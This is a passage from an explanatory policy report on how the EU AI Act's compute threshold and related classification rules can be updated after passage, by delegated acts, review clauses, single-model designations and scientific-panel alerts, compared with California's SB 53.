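# How evidence on AI risk can change AI laws after they pass: review clauses, delegated acts and threshold updates

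## How evidence can change a law after it has passed

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) contain procedures for changing their own scope or content after they pass. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, both single out the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change the EU threshold itself. According to the Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, it "shall" do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the Legislature can adopt it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California's SB 53*.

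A researcher who believes that one of these numbers is wrong therefore has to persuade different people in each place. In Brussels, they are the officials who would write the new number. The officials in Sacramento can only advise, so legislators, who may never read the evidence, would also have to vote for the change.

### Compute, models and lists

The quantity in both laws is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Both laws count operations cumulatively, and California's definition expressly includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law treats a model differently. Such a threshold is useful because a developer can calculate training compute before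 anyone has tested the model. However, training compute measures what went into the model, and legislators mostly care about what the model can do.

The AI Act applies its threshold to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The page *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however they reach the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a stricter class called models with systemic risk. In California the label applies to the company instead, and whoever has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer.

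Much of the AI Act concerns uses of AI rather than models. Article 5 lists banned practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses that remain lawful but must meet strict requirements, in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 as the first substantive amendment to the Act. The regulation added two banned practices, which concern AI systems that generate realistic non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, and postponed the requirements for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

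### Why legislators leave a law open, and what it costs

The most obvious reason to let evidence change a law after it passes is that the science is uncertain. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the more demanding predecessor of California's law, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". No such analysis could have determined in 2025 what a compute threshold should be in 2030. A legislature can still set a threshold, provided it also specifies how to correct it.

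A related reason is the speed of change, since a threshold that was right when the law passed can become wrong later. Article 51 gives two causes: algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, and hardware becomes more efficient, so more developers can afford to train models above the threshold. The Council of the EU's *Decision-making process*, a short official guide, describes the purpose of delegated acts in general as quick and flexible reaction, and its examples include food safety and plant health.

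The third reason has more to do with politics than with knowledge. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation. The final bill replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Future of Privacy Forum reports the change but doesn't discuss the motives. It looks like a compromise between people who wanted the definitions to keep pace with technology and people who feared that a regulator would change the law's scope. The definitions get a yearly review, but the Legislature decides whether to change them.

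Laws that can be updated after they pass give companies less legal certainty. A company planning a long training run just under a threshold cannot be sure that the threshold will be in the same place when the model is finished. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, treats the EU's threshold as an early test of whether rules can be both adaptable and predictable. When he wrote in April, the European Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (European Commission, 2026), a policy paper from the same month, does not really resolve the tension. It promises investors legal certainty and, in the next sentence, rules that the Commission will re-examine and update as technology changes.

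The other drawback is that power moves from elected legislators to an executive body. EU law limits this. According to the European Commission's *Implementing acts* page, a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law, the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation, and Parliament or Council can revoke the delegation. There is also some political pressure to use such powers sparingly. In its April paper, the Commission promised to request only strictly necessary powers in future, and reported that it had already deprioritised about 30% of the delegated and implementing acts planned for 2026. If the body that holds a power to update a law is reluctant to use it, researchers' evidence is less likely to change that law.

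### Five routes from evidence to a changed rule

Five kinds of procedure recur in AI law. They differ in who takes the decision and in how far the result binds anyone.

A delegated act is a binding EU measure by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law, subject to objection by Parliament or Council. (Implementing acts only settle the details of applying a law uniformly.) The Commission can use delegated acts only for the provisions that the law lists. In the AI Act, that list is in Article 97 and includes the compute threshold and the high-risk list, but not Article 5, which contains the bans. The Commission therefore cannot ban a use of AI by delegated act, no matter how strong the evidence against it. It has to propose a legislative amendment, which Parliament and Council must vote on. The two new bans were added this way. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus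 on AI* (2026), Parliament and Council justify them by the spread of "nudification" applications since the Act's adoption.

Delegated powers also differ in whether they have a deadline. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the 2026 amending regulation requires the Commission to adopt certain delegated acts on AI in regulated products by 2 August 2027. The Commission has no deadline for updating the compute threshold. It must do so "when necessary", and it makes the initial judgment of whether an update is necessary.

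A mandatory review with a report has a fixed timetable but an open outcome. This is the usual form of a review clause, a provision that obliges a public body to reassess all or part of a law by a set date or at set intervals. The AI Act's main review clauses are in *Article 112*, which requires the European Commission to check both lists once a year and to produce wider reports by August 2028 and August 2029. The Commission must take into account the findings of other EU bodies and of "other relevant bodies or sources", which can include academic work. It has to propose amendments only "if necessary", and a proposal has no legal force until Parliament and Council pass it. For the high-risk list, however, a review can lead directly to a delegated act, because the Commission already has the power to adopt one.

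Under the approach California chose, an expert agency studies the question and makes a recommendation to the legislature. The recommendation has no legal force. It changes the statute only if a legislator turns it into a bill and a majority votes for it, so the statute can stay the same even when the evidence has convinced the agency.

In agency rule-making, a statute authorises a department or official to issue regulations on a defined matter, and those regulations bind companies without a further legislative vote on each one. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General this kind of power. Agency rule-making resembles the EU's delegated acts, but a delegated act always has a waiting period in which either branch of the EU legislature can stop it.

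Updates to guidelines or codes change how people interpret or comply with a law without changing its text. Guidelines set out the regulator's interpretation, and a code of practice, which companies can sign, describes ways to meet a duty. Neither has the force of legislation, but both can matter a lot in practice. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026 say that a system can still be high-risk when a human is involved in its decisions, and many companies' obligations will depend on this interpretation. Member States must also take the Commission's guidelines into account when they lay down penalties. Updating guidelines or codes may well be the easiest way to act on a finding about how to test a model or reduce a risk, because nobody has to amend the law.

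### An EU delegated act, step by step

The AI Act sets out only part of the procedure. The rest comes from the Commission's general practice and from an agreement on law-making that the Commission, Parliament and Council signed in April 2016. The Council of the EU (2015) had circulated the text beforehand.

Commission staff first prepare a draft and must consult experts designated by each Member State. These experts receive the draft, the agenda and other relevant documents. Parliament and the Council receive the same documents at the same time and may send their own experts to the meetings. After the discussion, Commission staff must state their conclusions and how they intend to proceed, and the minutes record this. If the material content of the draft changes, the national experts get another chance to react. Outsiders have no right to attend, but the agreement allows the Commission to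 consult stakeholders at this stage. It also requires the Commission to issue indicative lists of planned delegated acts, so researchers can know that a draft is coming before it appears.

The Commission then publishes the draft for comment. According to its guidance, the comment period is usually four weeks, with exceptions for emergencies and for cases where the public has already contributed. For example, the draft on data access under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was open from 29 October to 26 November 2024, as MLex's *Digital platforms, researchers have until Nov. 26 to comment* (2024) reported. The Commission took comments on a climate-policy regulation over Christmas, from 8 December 2025 to 5 January 2026. It heard from 33 organisations and discussed their feedback with its expert group on 22 January. The Commission has since said that it will avoid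 counting the main holiday periods in consultations whenever possible. Even without a holiday, four weeks is too short to begin a study, though it is long enough to submit an existing one.

The end of the four-week feedback period is the formal evidence cut-off, after which a reviewing body accepts no new submissions or data for the current review. In practice, the text can still change for a little longer, until the Commission adopts the act, because officials have to consider the comments and consult the experts again. The explanatory memorandum published with the act must summarise the feedback and how the Commission used it.

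When the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously, and the objection period begins. EU laws generally allow two months for objections, extendable by two. The AI Act allows three, and either institution can add another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so absences and abstentions in effect help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their population. The act enters into force if neither institution objects within the period, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

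The example dates below are invented, to show how the stages fit together for a change to the AI Act.

| Stage | Length | Example | What outside evidence can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and expert consultation | No fixed length | Until 31 January 2027 | Shape the draft, including the choice of number |
| Public comment on the draft | Usually four weeks | 1 February to 1 March | Alter the text, through a formal submission |
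| Revision, with experts consulted again on changes | No fixed length | March and April | Alter the text, mainly if officials already have the evidence |
| Adoption and notification | One step | 3 May | Nothing further: the text is final |
| Objection period | Three months, or six if extended | Until 3 August, or 3 November | Help to stop the act, but not to amend it |

In the last row, Parliament and Council can block a delegated act or let it through, but they cannot amend it. Suppose the Commission adopted an act raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, and a new study then suggested that a smaller increase would be safer. The study could help to block the act, but the threshold would then stay at 10^25, and the Commission would have to draft a new act to set it anywhere in between.

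The three-month objection period starts only when Parliament and Council have received the act in all official languages, and under the 2016 agreement the Commission does not transmit ordinary delegated acts between 15 July and 20 August or between 22 December and 6 January. An act ready on 16 July would thus wait five weeks before the period began. Counting the comment period, changing the AI Act this way takes at least about four months from publication of the draft, unless Parliament and Council waive the rest of the objection period. It takes about seven months if one of them asks for more time, and any time the Commission spends on revision is extra. The 2026 amending regulation, a full legislative amendment, took roughly eight months from proposal to entry into force. That was unusually quick, with the original August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems approaching, but the comparison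 suggests that delegated acts save less time than is commonly thought. Their main advantage is that they do not need a majority in favour.

Article 97 of the AI Act also does not provide for the urgency procedure described in the 2016 agreement, under which a delegated act applies at once and the Commission repeals it if Parliament or Council objects. The Commission can use that procedure only where a law provides for it, so it could not immediately lower the threshold if tests showed that models well below 10^25 FLOP were dangerous. It could, however, classify an individual model as one with systemic risk by a separate decision, without changing the law.

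## The EU compute threshold for models with systemic risk

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. A delegated act can change this threshold. The provider of a model above it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 52(2), the provider may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute.

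Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^25. The largest developers passed this level some time ago. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the most of any 2023 model in the data of Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. When Parliament and Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, the threshold was therefore about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

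Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative and sets no fixed level of skill in, for example, chemistry or hacking, so a model that met it in 2023 may fall short in 2026 without having changed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes the same feature in a British government definition of frontier AI. Officials had dropped the word "today's" before "most advanced models", which implies that the frontier moves as models improve.

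### Why "the state of the art" points both up and down

The Commission must keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art" but has no deadline for doing so, and the phrase has at least two possible meanings, which lead to opposite decisions.

Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At five-fold a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years (5 × 5 × 5). To keep the threshold in the same proportion to the largest training runs over that period, the Commission would have to raise it from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 floating-point operations.

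To make the threshold mark the same capability every year, the Commission would have to keep lowering it, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the threshold would have to fall 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^23. The two results differ by a factor of 3,375.

| What the threshold tracks | Yearly change | Change over three years | Threshold after three years |
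|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | 4 times more compute | Up 64-fold | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| The largest training runs | 5 times more compute | Up 125-fold | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| A fixed level of capability | 1.5 times less compute | Down 3.4-fold | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| A fixed level of capability | 3 times less compute | Down 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| A fixed level of capability | 10 times less compute | Down 1,000-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 |

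The growth rates in the upper rows come from observed training runs. The efficiency rates in the lower rows are assumptions, and they span a wide range because nobody has measured them well for the largest models. Measuring them would mean training very large models repeatedly with different techniques, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. The uncertainty greatly affects how far the threshold should fall, but it matters much less for the conflict between the two readings, which end up 216-fold apart even with the slowest rates in the table.

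This December will be three years after the agreement of December 2023, so the table shows roughly where each reading would put the threshold now. If efficiency improves three-fold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Models at a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year but fall further behind the leading models.

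The text of the Act gives some support to each reading. The relative definition in Article 3(64) favours raising the threshold as the largest models grow. Article 51(3) names two developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms favour lowering the threshold, while more efficient hardware usually favours raising it, because it brings more developers above the threshold. On balance, the upward reading seems legally stronger, because the presumption exists to identify models that meet the definition. But a recital also calls for thresholds that strongly predict systemic risk, and a model's risk does not necessarily fall when a competitor trains a larger one.

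### How many models are above the threshold

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to figures Kumar and Manning take from the research organisation Epoch AI. That count is now certainly too low. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold in the following months.

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number up to the end of 2028. They start from the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth recorded from 2017 to 2023 and the 3.4-fold growth estimated from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre investment. They give the second rate three times the weight, which they acknowledge is a subjective choice. They then assign 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027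 and 2028, to training models for release. The rest goes to running models and to research experiments. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

That pattern explains most of the result. In the past, each group of models ten times larger than the last received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. Each larger model also needs about ten times as much compute, so the groups contain roughly the same number of models. Each time the largest training run grows tenfold, another group of similar size exceeds any fixed threshold. A threshold that rises with the largest run covers only the top group.

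The median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 with more than 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148). A threshold set at one tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year (interval 6 to 35).

These counts cover models worldwide, and the number with duties under the AI Act could be higher or lower. It could be lower because some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose to settle such cases by testing a model in four areas of cognition. The number could be higher because Epoch's database contains only notable models, and Kumar and Manning did not count models that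 other companies modify after release. Erben and colleagues separately forecast the number of models above 10^25 for three dates up to August 2026, with confidence intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. The upward trend is hard to doubt, but these totals are all too uncertain for an authority to use in planning its staffing.

### Raise it, keep it or lower it

The proposal to raise the threshold has the most visible support, and its most detailed version comes from within the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC worked closely with the AI Office to manage a pool of 15 outside experts studying how to classify general-purpose models. It published six of their studies in October 2025. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the findings to inform regulatory work under the Act, although each study carries a notice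 that it does not represent the Commission's position.

In their study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and leave the authority with too little attention for each. Staffing figures give this argument some support. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. If the law covered 165 models, there would be more than four for each member of the unit.

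Raising the threshold once would not achieve what Erben and colleagues want. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 would halve the number of models by the end of 2028, to about 81, which is still several times the target. The recommended figure also goes out of date quickly. The expert pool finished its work in June 2025, and by June 2026 the equivalent of 10^26 was already 4 to 5 × 10^26, at four- to five-fold growth a year. Growth is significant even over the months that a delegated act takes. At five-fold a year, the largest runs grow by a factor of 1.7 in four months and 2.6 in seven. Erben and colleagues therefore advise setting each threshold for the end of its review period, so a threshold reviewed after six months would need to allow for a doubling.

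Limited enforcement capacity is also a weak reason to raise the threshold, because it depends on the authority's budget and indicates little about how dangerous the models are. The Commission could hire more people, or it could keep the threshold where it is and give most of its attention to a few providers, while the rest keep their legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has urged the Commission to use its new powers early, recommended concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models.

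This is part of the case for keeping 10^25. Another reason is that a stable threshold lets providers know their duties before they start a training run, which typically takes two to six months. The Commission has also had the power to investigate and fine model providers only since 2 August 2026, so it has little experience of using the powers it would give up over models below a higher threshold. The efficiency calculation also suggests that a ten-fold increase would be risky. If the three-fold rate is right, a model trained with just under 10^26 at the end of 2026 would match one that took 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023, about 54 times the compute of Gemini Ultra. The law would then no longer presume systemic risk in some models far more capable than the leading models of 2023, to which the presumption originally applied.

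That last argument, if accepted in full, supports a lower threshold. By this reasoning, a capability that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2023 is still dangerous when a smaller developer can reach it with a tenth of the compute, and perhaps more so, because more people can then build it. Heim and Koessler recognise algorithmic efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold. But they also note, as do Erben and colleagues, that the danger may decline as society adapts, because defenders get better models too and institutions learn to cope with particular kinds of attack or failure.

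The practical objection to lowering the threshold is probably the more serious one. Lowering it to 3.7 × 10^23 would bring in many old models along with the efficient new ones. The law could exclude the old models by adding a condition about the date of development, but this would make the rule more complicated. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only if other regulatory tools had failed. One such tool is the Commission's power to classify a single model regardless of its compute, which works better for a few unusually efficient models than for a general trend toward efficiency.

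### A relative threshold or capability tests

Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run would spare the Commission from choosing a new number every year. Erben and colleagues describe a version set one order of magnitude below the largest known run, which would have been 5 × 10^24 in 2023, half the number in the Act. The main attraction is that the number of new models above the threshold would stay fairly steady each year, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast. The approach also fits the relative definition in Article 3(64) better than any fixed number can.

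Its drawback is that one company's decisions would determine another's legal duties. If the largest known run were 2 × 10^26, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, and a European model trained with 3 × 10^25 would be legally classed as having systemic risk. If an American competitor then disclosed a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the European model would no longer be in that class, although nothing about it had changed. The competitor could also time its disclosure to influence the threshold, a danger that Erben and colleagues mention. They suggest using the trend across many large models to make the measure more robust, and publishing expected future ranges so that developers can plan. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to "amend the thresholds", but lawyers could dispute whether replacing a number with a formula counts as an amendment.

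The law is aimed at models with high-impact capabilities, which capability tests would measure more directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the JRC studies, sets out how this could work. The authority would choose a varied set of benchmarks, which are standard tests in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. It would combine the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between models. In earlier research cited in the paper, three such dimensions explained 97% of the variation. Each model would get a single weighted score, and it would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as well as a chosen reference model. Weak models would not have to take every test,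 since a poor result on one benchmark would be enough to exclude them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrate the calculation with four benchmarks and more than 30 models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. They acknowledge that the dimensions are hard to interpret, that the results depend on which models and tests are included, and that a provider might make its model underperform on purpose. They recommend updating the whole procedure every six months.

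Using these tests still requires someone to decide whether the law should cover all models above a fixed capability or only those near the frontier. If GPT-4o stays the reference model, the capability level is fixed and the tests cover more models every year. If the authority replaces it with each new leading model, the tests follow the frontier and no longer cover older models. The tests also come late, because a benchmark can only be run on a working model.

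Industry seems wary of relying on tests alone. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as an imperfect proxy "for now", arguing that benchmarks saturate and go out of use too quickly to offer legal certainty. It asks for capability tests as an optional alternative. The Commission could already partly meet this request, because Article 51(1) mentions benchmarks as a basis for classification and Article 51(3) lets the Commission add to them by delegated act. Removing the compute presumption altogether would probably take a legislative amendment.

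Another option is to count users. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a "reach trigger" to complement compute and capability, under which providers would report how widely people use a model once it passes certain levels. This would cover a modest model that millions of people depend on, but only after its release.

### Does training compute still track capability?

All the options that keep a compute threshold assume that more training compute means a more capable model. This was a good assumption for several years, because developers made progress mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the assumption has become much weaker. Developers now get large improvements from reasoning at run time, when a model works through a problem at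 length before it answers. That computation happens each time someone uses the model, so most of it isn't counted in the training total.

Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less training of its own. How much of the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total depends on the counting rules in the Commission's guidelines.

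Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, meanwhile, usually adds only about 1% to the compute total. With improvements of that size, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, would perform like one trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the presumption would not apply to it.

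Defenders of the threshold usually reply that compute was only meant as a first filter. Heim and Koessler describe it as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it because it is easy to calculate, it can be estimated before a model exists, it is hard to fake without making the model worse, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. Better proxies exist, including "effective compute", which adjusts the total for algorithmic progress, but they are much harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests to decide which safety measures those models need.

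Using compute as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint that it measures risk badly, as long as the filter errs on the side of catching too much. Evaluators can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no attention unless the Commission singles it out. This defence is therefore hard to reconcile with a higher threshold, and Heim, who co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the JRC study, has in effect argued for both. The two positions are compatible only if models between 10^25 and 10^26 are low-risk, or if the Commission monitors that range by other means.

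The threshold is legally just one route into the class, but Caputo expects it to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only route with a clear cut-off and the AI Office has limited resources. If he is right, much of the classification will in practice depend on the threshold. His wider claim that scaling up pretraining was close to its limit in early 2025 was disputed at the time. Erben and colleagues, writing a few months later, agreed that the link between pretraining and capability had weakened. They thought compute thresholds would become useless if developers stopped increasing training compute and only improved existing models using little compute, but they saw no sign that this had happened.

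### What governments and experts asked for, and what followed

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already lets providers contest the consequences of crossing the threshold, so the experts presumably wanted a fuller mechanism. Combining the two changes makes sense because setting the threshold too low matters less if harmless models have a reliable way out.

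The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and this seems to have happened, since the 2026 amending regulation left Article 51 unchanged. The JRC studies, which recommended a threshold of 10^26, came out in October 2025.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year, drawn up in February 2026, included a review of the compute threshold. The Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which suggests that officials were more likely to change the threshold than the criteria. As of April, however, the Commission had still not committed to amending the threshold.

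The European Commission's copy of Article 51, based on the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act since then. It has therefore begun enforcing the rules on models with systemic risk using a threshold that its outside experts advised it to change.

### Measurements that would help to settle the choice

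Whether the law should follow the frontier as it advances or stay at a fixed level of capability is a choice about the law's purpose, which experiments cannot settle. Erben and colleagues list it among the questions for policymakers. Once the Commission has chosen, several measurements would narrow the range of sensible thresholds.

The most useful evidence would probably come from safety evaluations of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because the main proposal would release them from the presumption of systemic risk. Evaluators would test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, after adding the best available improvements, including extended reasoning at run time. Consistently low risk would support raising the threshold. If several models were dangerous, the case for raising it to 10^26 would be very weak, whatever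 the size of the AI Office.

Better estimates of algorithmic efficiency would show how fast a threshold tied to capability has to fall. The standard method is an ablation study, in which researchers retrain a model without one technique and measure how much worse it gets. Few outsiders can pay for this at a large scale, so Erben and colleagues ask whether the enforcement authorities could fund some targeted studies. Similar comparisons could estimate how much extra training compute would match the gains from distillation and run-time reasoning, which would show how far below the threshold a highly capable model can be.

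The AI Office could fill other gaps mostly by keeping records. Providers must notify the Commission when their models cross the threshold, so the Office should be able to publish the number of models in each range of compute without naming them. Those figures would replace forecasts that differ by a factor of 80. The Office could also record how many staff hours a thorough evaluation takes. Together, these figures would show whether 36 people can handle the work under the present threshold and, if not, how much higher it would have to be.

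## EU decisions on single models and alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can also place a single model in the stricter class without changing the threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b), in the text published by the European Commission, it may decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model from the AI Act's scientific panel to the AI Office. The provider then has the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold. These decisions follow no fixed schedule, so new evidence can start the process at any time. Parliament and Council have no objection period, because the decision applies the law to one model without amending it.

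The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has or will have high-impact capabilities, which in practice usually means crossing the compute threshold. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the provider did not report, it may designate the model as having systemic risk. A credible outside estimate that a company has crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission is therefore probably the simplest evidence a researcher can bring. The researcher does not have to show that the model is dangerous, because the law presumes that a model above the threshold is.

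### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

For a model below the threshold, the Commission must consider seven criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's online copy of the text, lists the first four. The other three concern test results and the number of users.

| Criterion | Details in the annex | What outside researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | The number of adjustable values in the model | Exact if the model is free to download, otherwise a rough estimate |
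| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens (small units of text or other data) | Mostly what the provider chooses to publish |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or estimated cost, time or energy | Estimates from model size and data, or from chips and training time |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Types of data, the state of the art for each, and special types such as biological sequences | Visible to anyone who can use the model |
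| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Including the range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Most of it, given enough access to the model |
| (f) Reach among businesses | High impact presumed from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Little, because the provider holds the records |
| (g) Registered end-users | The number of users | Little, apart from figures that companies disclose |

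Recital 111 (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires an overall assessment of these criteria. The annex gives them no weights, so a strong result on one can presumably offset a weak result on another. Outside research can contribute most to criterion (e). The legal test is whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced models, so an evaluation that finds a dangerous capability in a small model will be more useful if researchers also run the same test on the leading ones.

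Data on reach sometimes become public for reasons unrelated to the AI Act. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to March 2026 under the Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That figure covers the users of one service, whereas Annex XIII of the AI Act concerns the users of a model, which can run inside many services.

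Even a precise user count may not be enough to designate a model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that Annex XIII remains tied to a definition of systemic risk that covers only "the most advanced" models. A smaller model deeply integrated into critical infrastructure could then cause widespread harm without qualifying. The Commission could cite the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) to argue for designating such a model anyway, but the provider would cite the definition in reply.

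Article 52(4) also empowers the Commission to amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "by specifying and updating the criteria". For example, it could name particular benchmarks or take account of computation at run time, which the training total mostly misses. The procedure and the objection period are the same as for changing the threshold. The Commission cannot use this power to change the definitions of a general-purpose model or of high-impact capabilities, because those are in Article 3. An amendment does not look imminent, because the Commission gave this work lower priority in its plans for 2026.

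### What a qualified alert requires

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from associated countries such as Norway. The Commission publishes the members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio is a member, as are Marius Hobbhahn, Markus Anderljung and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who each co-wrote one of the studies on thresholds and classification described above.

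Article 90 of the EU AI Act allows the scientific panel to issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk. This is a much lower standard than proof. The alert must include a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, including any it gathered on its own initiative.

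Agreement among the members may be harder to get. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The panel's own rules may allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. That would make a majority easier to reach.

The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until the panel supplies it. After informing the European AI Board, the Office can demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. It can also close the alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the implementing rules guarantee only that the Office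 will consider them.

The two articles do not quite match. The only kind of alert that Article 52(4) mentions as leading to designation is one about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 would seem the more natural starting point. This probably matters little, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

### How an outside finding can reach the panel

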